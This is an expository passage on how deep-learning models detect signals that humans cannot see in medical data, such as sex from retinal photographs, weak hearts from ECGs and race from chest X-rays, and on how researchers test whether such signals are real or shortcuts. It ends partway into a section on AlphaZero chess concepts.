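A fundus photograph, taken through the pupil, shows blood vessels branching out from the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It also shows the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 1.78 million of these photographs from 284,335 patients. Some came from UK Biobank, a British health study that photographed mostly white, non-diabetic volunteers with one type of camera. The rest came from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service whose clinics used several types of camera and photographed mostly Hispanic patients with diabetes.

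The researchers measured how well a network predicted sex by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and on 999 from EyePACS. For comparison, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, asked 26 ophthalmologists to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

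Poplin and colleagues predicted other facts with less success. Their estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average in UK Biobank, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age. For smoking, the AUC was 0.71, and estimates of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the mean. A network they trained to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years reached an AUC of 0.70. SCORE, a standard risk calculator, reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. The photographs contain information about heart risk, but most of it seems to overlap with what a doctor can learn by asking the patient's age and measuring blood pressure.

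Poplin and colleagues tested their network on two validation sets, but it had trained on other patients from the same two sources, so these were i.i.d. tests. They argue that their predictions are likely to generalise because the results agree across both sets. However, the network could have learned a different pattern for each source.

Photographs from a source not used in training provide a harder test. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on UK Biobank photographs with a tool that requires no programming. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network's accuracy was 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on those from an independent source. Its advantage over guessing therefore shrank by about a fifth. Some of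 that loss may come from shortcuts peculiar to UK Biobank, but poorer photographs or a different mix of patients could also cause it.

The same review describes a network by Munk and colleagues that predicted sex from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the retina's layers in three dimensions. Its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for fundus photographs. Since the two instruments work differently, a quirk of fundus cameras is unlikely to fully explain how networks can predict sex from images of the retina.

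### How men's and women's retinas differ

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of the photograph mattered. Ophthalmologists reviewed the maps without knowing what they were meant to explain, and judged that the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78 of 100 cases and the blood vessels in 71. A heat map shows which region affects a network's output, but not what the network measures there. These maps also came from smaller networks than the ones that scored 0.97.

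Ophthalmologists suggested many explanations, from the thickness of the optic nerve head to traces of mascara or eyelashes in the picture. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested several with their own network, which correctly classified the sex in 82.9% of new UK Biobank photographs. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, so one hypothesis was that this leaves a distinctive pattern among the retina's light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and no Y, so they should lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. The result does not rule out mascara, though, because people with Turner syndrome usually live as women.

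The researchers then covered each part of 120 photographs in turn with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the output in 80% of the photographs. They also looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and found that the angles between the blood vessels leaving the disc differ between men and women.

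Yamashita and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by starting from anatomy. Earlier measurements had shown that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. A formula that combined vessel angles with measurements such as the shape of the disc and the colour around it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), a later paper by the same group, reports differences that include a more oval disc and higher green and blue values in women.

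Delavari and colleagues looked for differences more systematically. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not use diseases that are more common in one sex. With just 3,306 training photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. They then made heat maps and altered photographs so that the network's prediction shifted toward male or female. The photographs shifted toward male gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used these images to draw up 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, such as "men's retinas have more vessel branches".

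They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400, and five passed. Men's vessels had a greater total length, with more branches and branching points. Their vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the disc was darker.

The second test mattered because small samples exaggerate the differences that pass. In the first test, men and women differed in the number of branching points by almost one standard deviation. In the second, they differed by only 0.3, and the difference in optic disc size, 0.7 in the first test, was too small to pass. Two of the five surviving differences passed only narrowly. The 500 photographs also came from 367 patients, with both eyes of some patients included, so the statistics slightly overstate the strength of the evidence.

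None of these differences nearly explains an AUC of 0.97. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the means differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a random man will have a higher value than a random woman only about 58% of the time. Combining $n$ independent measurements of this kind gives a difference of $0.3\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. An AUC of 0.97 requires a difference of about 2.7, or roughly 80 such measurements, and the three that describe the vessel network are far from independent. Larger networks may be combining many weak clues, as in the earlier illustration with 400 numbers, or using a few strong ones that nobody has found.

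### Teaching people to see the difference

To test whether people could learn to use the features, Delavari and colleagues gave their ophthalmologists about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the right answers. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists correctly picked the man's eye in 65.9% of new pairs. A group of 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of reading such photographs gave the experts no advantage.

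When people choose between two images, their percentage correct can be compared directly with an AUC, so after a quarter of an hour they were almost as good as the small network they had learned from, at least on the harder of its two test sets. They were still far below the AUC of 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported. No group practised without seeing the presentation, so people may also have learned things from the practice pairs that the presentation didn't cover.

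Judging one photograph at a time is harder. Dieck and colleagues made an online quiz that included a tutorial on vessel angles and 50 practice photographs. The 210 people who completed it classified 54% of the test photographs correctly on average, which was better than chance. The best of them reached about 70%, while the network reached 82.9%. Dieck and colleagues conclude that networks use other features that are still unknown.

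Before 2020, nobody could see sex in retinal photographs. People can now use some of the differences between male and female retinas, so those differences no longer count as shortcuts if the perception-based definition covers only features that people cannot use. The remaining differences, which probably account for most of the best networks' success, still count as shortcuts under that definition.

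### Detecting a weak heart from its electrical activity

With each beat, the heart's left ventricle pushes out part of the blood it holds. The ejection fraction is the share that leaves:

$$\text{ejection fraction}=\frac{V_{\text{full}}-V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{full}}},$$

where $V_{\text{full}}$ is the volume of blood just before the beat and $V_{\text{after}}$ the volume left behind. A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after the beat has an ejection fraction of 58%. A low value can cause no symptoms for a long time, but doctors can treat it if they find it. To measure it, they use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. An electrocardiogram, for which a nurse sticks electrodes to the patient's skin, is much cheaper and more common, but it records voltages rather than volumes.

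Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, used paired electrocardiograms and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to train a network to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the electrocardiogram alone. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on 52,870 other patients. It flagged 86.3% of those with an ejection fraction that low and cleared 85.7% of the rest.

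Even so, most positive results would be false in a general population, where the condition is uncommon. If 30 out of 1,000 people had it, the network would flag about 26 of them and 139 of the other 970, so only about one in six flagged people would have the condition.

Some of these false alarms may be early warnings. Among patients whose echocardiogram was normal at first, those the network had flagged were four times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later. Paul Friedman, the paper's senior author, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the network was "presumably" picking up subtle changes that come before the muscle weakens. If he is right, the finding would be strong evidence of a real physical signal. But a network that recognised signs of some other heart disease, such as damage from an old heart attack, could produce the same result, because patients with those signs are also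 more likely to develop a weak heart.

Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, write that networks can detect patterns in electrocardiograms that are "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters". Cardiologists know some signs that often go with a weak heart, including those of an old heart attack, so they may recognize part of what the network uses. It is harder to say how much of the signal people cannot perceive in electrocardiograms than in retinal photographs, where experts at first identified sex no better than chance.

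### A randomised trial

An accurate network may still make no difference to patients, for example if their doctors would have found the problem anyway. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports EAGLE, a trial of the Mayo Clinic's network in everyday care. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics or hospitals either to see the network's results or to work as usual. The teams' 22,641 patients had no earlier diagnosis of heart failure and had an electrocardiogram as part of their normal care.

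The network analysed every patient's electrocardiogram, but only the teams in the intervention group received the results, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. If a result was positive, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so got a reminder.

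The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days. Under usual care, 1.6% of patients received this diagnosis, compared with 2.1% where teams saw the results, or five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of diagnosis of 1% to 61%.

The network also analysed the control group's electrocardiograms, so Yao and colleagues could compare patients with positive results between groups. These patients made up 6% of the total.

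| Patients with a positive result | Usual care | Results shown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Received a diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% |

For every 100 such patients, the alerts led to 11 or 12 more echocardiograms and five more diagnoses. If the extra diagnoses all came from the extra scans, more than four in ten of those scans found a weak heart, slightly more than the 38% of scans that did so when doctors ordered them without an alert. So the alerts led doctors to scan patients whom they would not otherwise have scanned in those 90 days, and who were as likely to have the condition as the patients they would have scanned anyway.

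The trial does not show what information in the electrocardiogram makes this possible. The control group got no alerts, rather than alerts based on something simpler such as age, sex and medical history. If the network was mainly estimating age from the trace, an alert for old patients might have worked almost as well. The emails and reminders may also have contributed to the effect by prompting clinicians to act on suspicions they already had.

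The trial also does not show that patients lived longer or felt better, because it counted diagnoses. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a second trial among hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists, described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Its main reported result was also a count of diagnoses. Balakumar and Chan (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction* that the network improved early detection at this one hospital without increasing the number of echocardiograms.

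### Three kinds of evidence that a feature is signal

Evidence that an imperceptible feature is signal can come from accurate predictions at new sites, a known physical cause, or a randomised trial in which using the feature improves outcomes, but each kind of evidence leaves a different doubt.

| Evidence | Sex from the retina | Low ejection fraction from the electrocardiogram | What it cannot rule out |
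|---|---|---|---|
| Success at new sites | Yes, with a loss of accuracy | Yes, though results vary | A misleading pattern that all the sites share |
| A located physical cause | In part: vessels, disc and colour | Assumed rather than located | That the network mostly uses something else |
| Better outcomes in a trial | No obvious use to test | More diagnoses, but no demonstrated health benefit | That a simpler clue would do as well |

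Researchers have continued to test electrocardiogram networks at new sites, partly because companies now sell them. The Mayo Clinic has licensed its network to Anumana and to Eko, a maker of digital stethoscopes. Some of the researchers who built the network may profit from the agreement with Eko, so independent tests are important. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the network a "breakthrough" designation. This designation speeds up the review of a promising device but does not permit its sale.

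The FDA has since cleared a device of this type, which *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes. Researchers tested it in four health systems in different parts of the United States. It remained accurate, but there were problems with signal format compatibility. A network may depend on how a machine stores a trace, which can change even if the patient's heart has not.

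Other results are less uniform. The review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that a network built by Yagi and colleagues did well on data from its own institution but unevenly elsewhere. It also describes a European test of a network for the same task, in which 96% of the patients the network cleared had normal pumping, but only 39.9% of those it flagged had a weak heart. The second figure depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients tested, so it does not by itself show that the network performed worse on these patients. The review adds that the network was only moderately successful at predicting which of them would develop a weak heart later.

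Researchers have explained more of the signal for sex in retinal photographs than the one for weak hearts in electrocardiograms, but they have done much less to put it to use. Doctors can learn a patient's sex without a photograph, so a trial would have no obvious purpose. Delavari and colleagues chose the task because most medical image collections record sex, which makes it convenient for developing methods to find new signs of disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), a later paper by members of the same team, examines how a diabetic eye disease differs between men and women.

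### Confounders that every site shares

Success at new sites is convincing only if the new sites lack the confounders present at the old ones. A confounder is something that correlates with the label and is detectable in the input but isn't what the researchers want to measure. A network that relies on a confounder present at every site will pass every external test.

If mascara left faint marks in fundus photographs, for example, a network could use them to recognise women in London as well as in Vancouver. Medication might cause a similar problem in electrocardiograms, because some heart drugs alter the trace and patients already being treated for a weak heart are more likely to take them. A network could then learn to detect the effects of the drugs. Testing at more hospitals would not expose this, since doctors prescribe much the same drugs in many countries. By contrast, external tests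 can expose a clue that differs between hospitals, such as the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays.

This objection is right about what external tests can prove, but other evidence partly answers it. Mascara cannot change the angle at which blood vessels leave the optic disc, so at least that part of the retinal signal is anatomical. The medication explanation is also less plausible for EAGLE, because the trial excluded patients already diagnosed with heart failure, although some participants may have taken the same drugs for other reasons, such as high blood pressure.

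Researchers can also match groups on known confounders. In the study of diabetic eye disease, the team matched men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, where they work. Matching prevents a network from using differences in those factors, but not differences that nobody has considered.

Under the shift-based definition, a feature that depends on a confounder is a shortcut only if the confounder fails somewhere the designers want to use the network. A network that detected a drug would keep finding weak hearts as long as doctors prescribed that drug to the same kinds of patients. But EAGLE was meant to find undiagnosed patients, most of whom would not be taking a drug for a weak heart. The intended shift therefore includes the move from treated to untreated patients, even within the same hospital.

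The most direct tests change the suspected confounder and leave everything else alone. Researchers could photograph the same women's retinas with and without mascara, or test a network on children, few of whom wear it. They could also take electrocardiograms and echocardiograms of heart patients before and after the patients start a drug. If the network's score changes as soon as the drug alters the electrocardiogram, while the ejection fraction stays the same, the network is at least partly detecting the treatment.

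## Race and diet read from X-rays

Neural networks can usually predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient identifies as Asian, Black or White, although most radiologists believe this is close to impossible. Researchers in the retina and electrocardiogram studies wanted to predict what the invisible signal revealed, but doctors don't need a network to find out a patient's race. The concern is that a network trained to find disease will also learn to detect race without being trained to, and that this will affect its diagnoses.

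This concern combines three claims: the X-ray contains information about race, the diagnostic network encodes that information in its internal numbers, and the diagnosis depends on it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network may not encode everything in the X-ray, and what it does encode may not affect its diagnosis.

### Predicting race at three hospitals

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. They trained a network on each collection and tested it on new patients from all three. The table gives each network's AUC for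 distinguishing Black patients from patients of other races, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network trained in | Tested in Boston | Tested at Stanford | Tested at Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The lowest AUC for any racial group at any of the three hospitals was 0.914, for Asian patients at Emory. Other networks distinguished Black from White patients in chest CT scans with an AUC of 0.96, which fell to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and 0.91 for neck X-rays. The chest X-ray networks lost little accuracy at new hospitals, so they were evidently not relying on one hospital's practices.

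Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could also identify race from X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later found that a chest X-ray model encoded significantly more information about race than radiologists could extract.

### Looking for a familiar explanation

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether differences in body weight, bone density or disease could explain the results. They first tried to predict race from such factors without the images. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density combined with age gave 0.61, and the diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65, while networks that used the images exceeded 0.95.

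These tests only put a limit on how much the recorded values can explain. Body mass index is a single number, but an X-ray also shows where the patient carries the weight. A more informative test holds a factor roughly constant and checks whether networks can still predict race from the image. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays had no recorded finding. To test bone density, the researchers capped the brightness of the images at 60%, which hides much of the detail in bone. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.96 in Boston and 0.94 at Stanford, although some trace of bone may have remained.

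A network trained on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which doesn't fit this pattern. The paper doesn't discuss this drop. The network may have lost a useful clue, or balancing the diseases may have left too few images to train on. Gichoya and colleagues also accept that several factors together could partly explain how networks identify race, since many weak clues can add up.

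### Images that no longer look like X-rays

The researchers also trained networks on damaged images to find out where the information about race lies. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports many of the figures. After the researchers removed the low frequencies, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, but networks still predicted race well. With only a narrow band of fairly high frequencies left, the AUC for White patients was 0.84. When the researchers shrank the images to 4 × 4 pixels, the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.66.

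No single part of the image was essential either. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and blanked out any one of them, the AUC for White patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with each of the top three squares, but only 0.60 with the bottom centre square.

Damage had a larger effect when the researchers altered only the test images. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise and to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur. These networks had learned from clear images, so part of the fall may come from the mismatch between training and test images rather than from lost information.

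Sixteen grey squares can't show the shape of a rib, and fine detail alone can't show a patient's overall build, so the networks probably use several kinds of information. This makes race hard to remove from the images. Banerjee and colleagues could hide it only by degrading the images so much that they would expect diagnosis to suffer too.

### Machines and settings

Some of the information may come from how hospitals take and process X-rays rather than from patients' bodies. Technicians choose the direction of the beam and how much of the body to include, and software converts the detector's readings into shades of grey. If very sick patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and patients of one race tend to arrive at hospital sicker, then traces of the portable machine would help predict race. This could happen in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, so success at all three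 hospitals does not rule out this explanation.

Gichoya and colleagues partly addressed this by training networks on images from a single machine or hospital location, and these networks still predicted race well. The researchers also assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals had imaged all patients the same way regardless of race.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) gives reason to doubt that presumption. Lotter found that the way an X-ray was taken influences how networks recognise race, and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias. Underdiagnosis means wrongly declaring a patient healthy, which can leave patients without treatment when they most need it (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*). Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on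 Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe technical settings such as the view as major contributors to race prediction. The tests with a single machine do not rule out the influence of these settings, because technicians can use the same machine differently for different patients.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a study that predicted race from an X-ray's histogram, which shows how many pixels have each shade of grey but not where they are. Differences in exposure or processing could change a histogram, but so could differences in patients' bodies.

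In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

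It is still unclear how much of the information about race in chest X-rays comes from settings, patients' bodies or differences in their health. A single anatomical cause would be surprising because, as Gichoya and colleagues note, genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

### Predicting who avoids beer and refried beans

Race could plausibly affect an X-ray through a patient's body, health or medical care. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, habits with no plausible medical link to the image. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate, while an NYU summary calls the results highly accurate and attributes them to unintended patterns in the data.

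A network can achieve moderate accuracy without learning anything about knees. For example, suppose half the patients come from a clinic where 30% avoid refried beans, and half from another where 70% do. A network that recognises the clinic, perhaps from traces of its X-ray machine, can give every patient from the second clinic a higher score. If we pick one patient who avoids beans and one who doesn't, the chance that the avoider comes from the second clinic and the other from the first is $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. The chance that both come from the same clinic is 0.42, and the network is then right half the time. Its AUC is therefore

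$$0.49+\tfrac{1}{2}\times0.42=0.70 .$$

A patient's age or sex could provide a similar link, if the X-ray reveals it and eating habits vary with it.

Heat maps do little to prevent this mistake. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the predictions about refried beans came with spurious heat maps. Highlighting an area of the knee can make a prediction look medically meaningful even when it depends on something unrelated to the joint.

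Correcting for one hidden variable may not help much either. According to ZME Science's report on the study, several shortcuts can be intertwined, which makes them hard to isolate and correct. In the example above, researchers could remove the difference between clinics by balancing the data, but the network might still use age.

Hill and colleagues call for "extraordinary scrutiny" in interpreting such models. Hill says in the ZME Science article that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine. The researchers who studied sex in retinal photographs met part of that burden by turning heat maps into specific hypotheses and testing them on new photographs. Anyone who claimed that refried beans affect the knee would need to do the same, and check that the pattern also appeared within a single clinic.

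If the aim is to learn how diet affects knees, the networks in this example rely on a shortcut under both definitions. People can't see diet in the X-rays, and the networks' predictions would fail at a clinic where the same machine served patients with different eating habits. Someone who only wanted to guess the diets of new patients at the same two clinics could still use the networks.

### From the image to the diagnosis

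Gichoya's networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to find pneumonia is not trained to predict race, so researchers have to test separately whether it encodes race and whether its diagnoses depend on race.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The image contains information about race | A network trained to predict race succeeds on new patients | Whether a diagnostic network learns it |
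| The diagnostic network encodes race | A simple classifier can predict race from the network's internal numbers | Whether the diagnosis uses it |
| The diagnosis depends on race | Changing the racial information, but not the signs of disease, changes the diagnosis | Whether the dependence is justified |

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race. They trained the network on the Boston X-rays, froze it, and trained a simple classifier to predict race from its internal numbers. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that networks are likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making", but their experiment did not test whether the network used race to detect disease.

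Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) stress in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a network uses such information. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker's work found that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The ImageNet network had never learned to diagnose anything, so general measurements of texture and brightness may be enough for a diagnostic network to encode race, even if race played no part in how it learned to diagnose.

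How strongly a network encodes race also depends on its training. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) reports that a foundation model, a large network meant for reuse in many tasks, separated racial groups more clearly than a network trained for diagnosis on CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen found much weaker encoding in their own diagnostic networks, with an AUC of 0.64 on Boston X-rays and 0.62 on Stanford ones. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient and randomly altered the images during training. They also included Hispanic patients as a fourth group, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Banerjee and colleagues. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) also reports that altering training images makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

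A little algebra shows how a network can encode race without using it. Let $h$ be the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer. Suppose the network computes its diagnosis score as $u\cdot h$, and that a classifier can predict race from $w\cdot h$, where $w$ is a direction of length one. We can remove the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ by replacing $h$ with $h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$. The diagnosis score is then

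$$u\cdot h' = u\cdot h-(w\cdot h)(u\cdot w).$$

If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, $u\cdot w=0$, so removing the information about race leaves the score the same, however accurately $w\cdot h$ predicts race. Otherwise, removing it changes the score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also treat encoding and linear use as separate questions in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

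Neither outcome would be conclusive. If the score changes, that may be because signs of disease also lie partly along $w$. If it stays the same, earlier layers may already have used race to compute other numbers in $h$. A better test would change race in the X-ray itself without changing the signs of disease, but nobody knows how to isolate race in the image.

### Whether stronger encoding means less fairness

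Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for dependence in networks' errors. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnostic task, the demographic attribute, the training algorithm and its settings. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any finding. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could predict the attribute from the network's internal numbers, and the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network misses.

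Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no finding, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) had proposed this kind of correlation as a test for shortcut learning.

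The correlation is better evidence that a network uses a feature than encoding alone, but Yang and colleagues themselves point out that a network need not use what it encodes. Error rates can also differ between groups for other reasons, such as age or the mix of diseases. Sutariya and Petersen report that the higher rates of missed disease earlier researchers had found for Black patients tended to disappear once Glocker and colleagues accounted for such differences.

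Sutariya and Petersen's own experiments also give mixed evidence on whether reducing a network's encoding of race makes it fairer. When they blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, the AUC for race on Stanford X-rays fell from 0.62 to 0.57. But the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079, and diagnosis became less accurate. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the AUC for race only to 0.59, but the difference between groups shrank to 0.068 and diagnosis was almost as accurate as before. These are only two interventions, but the one that reduced the encoding of race more did not make the network fairer.

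### Moving a network to another hospital

A network that uses race can go wrong at a new hospital even if it predicts race perfectly there. For example, suppose a disease affects 20% of patients in group A and 10% in group B at the training hospital. A certain shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, whichever group they belong to. To find the odds of disease for someone with the shadow, we multiply the odds before seeing the X-ray by six:

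$$\text{group A: } \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times6=1.5, \qquad \text{group B: } \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times6\approx0.67 .$$

These odds correspond to probabilities of 60% and 40%. A network that flags patients above 50% will flag the patient from group A and clear the one from group B. At a new hospital where 15% of both groups have the disease, the right probability for both patients is about 51%, so the network should flag both. If it still uses the old rates, it will miss the patient from group B.

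People cannot see the signal in this example, but it predicts race at both hospitals. Under the shift-based definition, it is still a shortcut for diagnosis because its link to the disease changes. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, such as through socioeconomic status, and that these effects can vary by place and time. Other demographic links are more stable. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk, so Yang and colleagues argue that a network's reliance on sex should match its true causal effect.

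If unequal access to care had produced a link at every hospital, the shift-based definition would not classify it as a shortcut. An objection to using race would then have to be based on the harm it does, which is one of the reasons Bell and Wang found for calling a correlation spurious.

Yang and colleagues also tested methods for making networks fairer. Some give more weight to groups on which the network does badly, while others train the network so that a second network has difficulty predicting demographic information from it. On new Boston patients, the rate of missed enlarged hearts could differ by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Such methods could close this gap with similar overall accuracy. But when the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, fairer networks tended to differ more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched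 the actual rates.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. In five of the 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between the two gaps was positive but weak.

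A network trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the training hospital. Choosing the one that encoded demographics least gave fairer results elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap. This makes sense if networks learn each group's disease rate at the training hospital and apply it elsewhere, because a network that cannot distinguish the groups cannot apply different rates to them. The result is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. For race, it rests on the Stanford X-rays alone, because the other four outside collections did not include patients' race.

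## Teaching grandmasters chess concepts found in AlphaZero

A grandmaster can see everything on the board that a chess program can, whereas a radiologist cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray. If the grandmaster misses a move that the program finds, the grandmaster may lack a concept that would make the move worth considering, and in that case teaching might help.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules, without human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero played against itself, at first randomly, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to bring its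 estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and the network's internal numbers. The match may be weaker in the deeper layers of such networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may drop information that the network no longer needs, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that they contain new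 concepts.

### Finding a concept as a direction

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They had described the work earlier in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Chess players had already learned ideas by studying AlphaZero's games, but this mostly reveals ideas that people can recognise. Schut and colleagues started from the network's internal numbers instead.

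As in the earlier account of superposition, the researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. They write this direction as a list $v$ with one entry for each number in the output. If a position produces the output $z$, then $v\cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find $v$ without knowing what to look for, they compare two continuations from the same position: the one AlphaZero's search chose and one it rated as worse. Let $z_t^+$ be the layer's output after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ its output after $t$ moves of the worse one. They then solve

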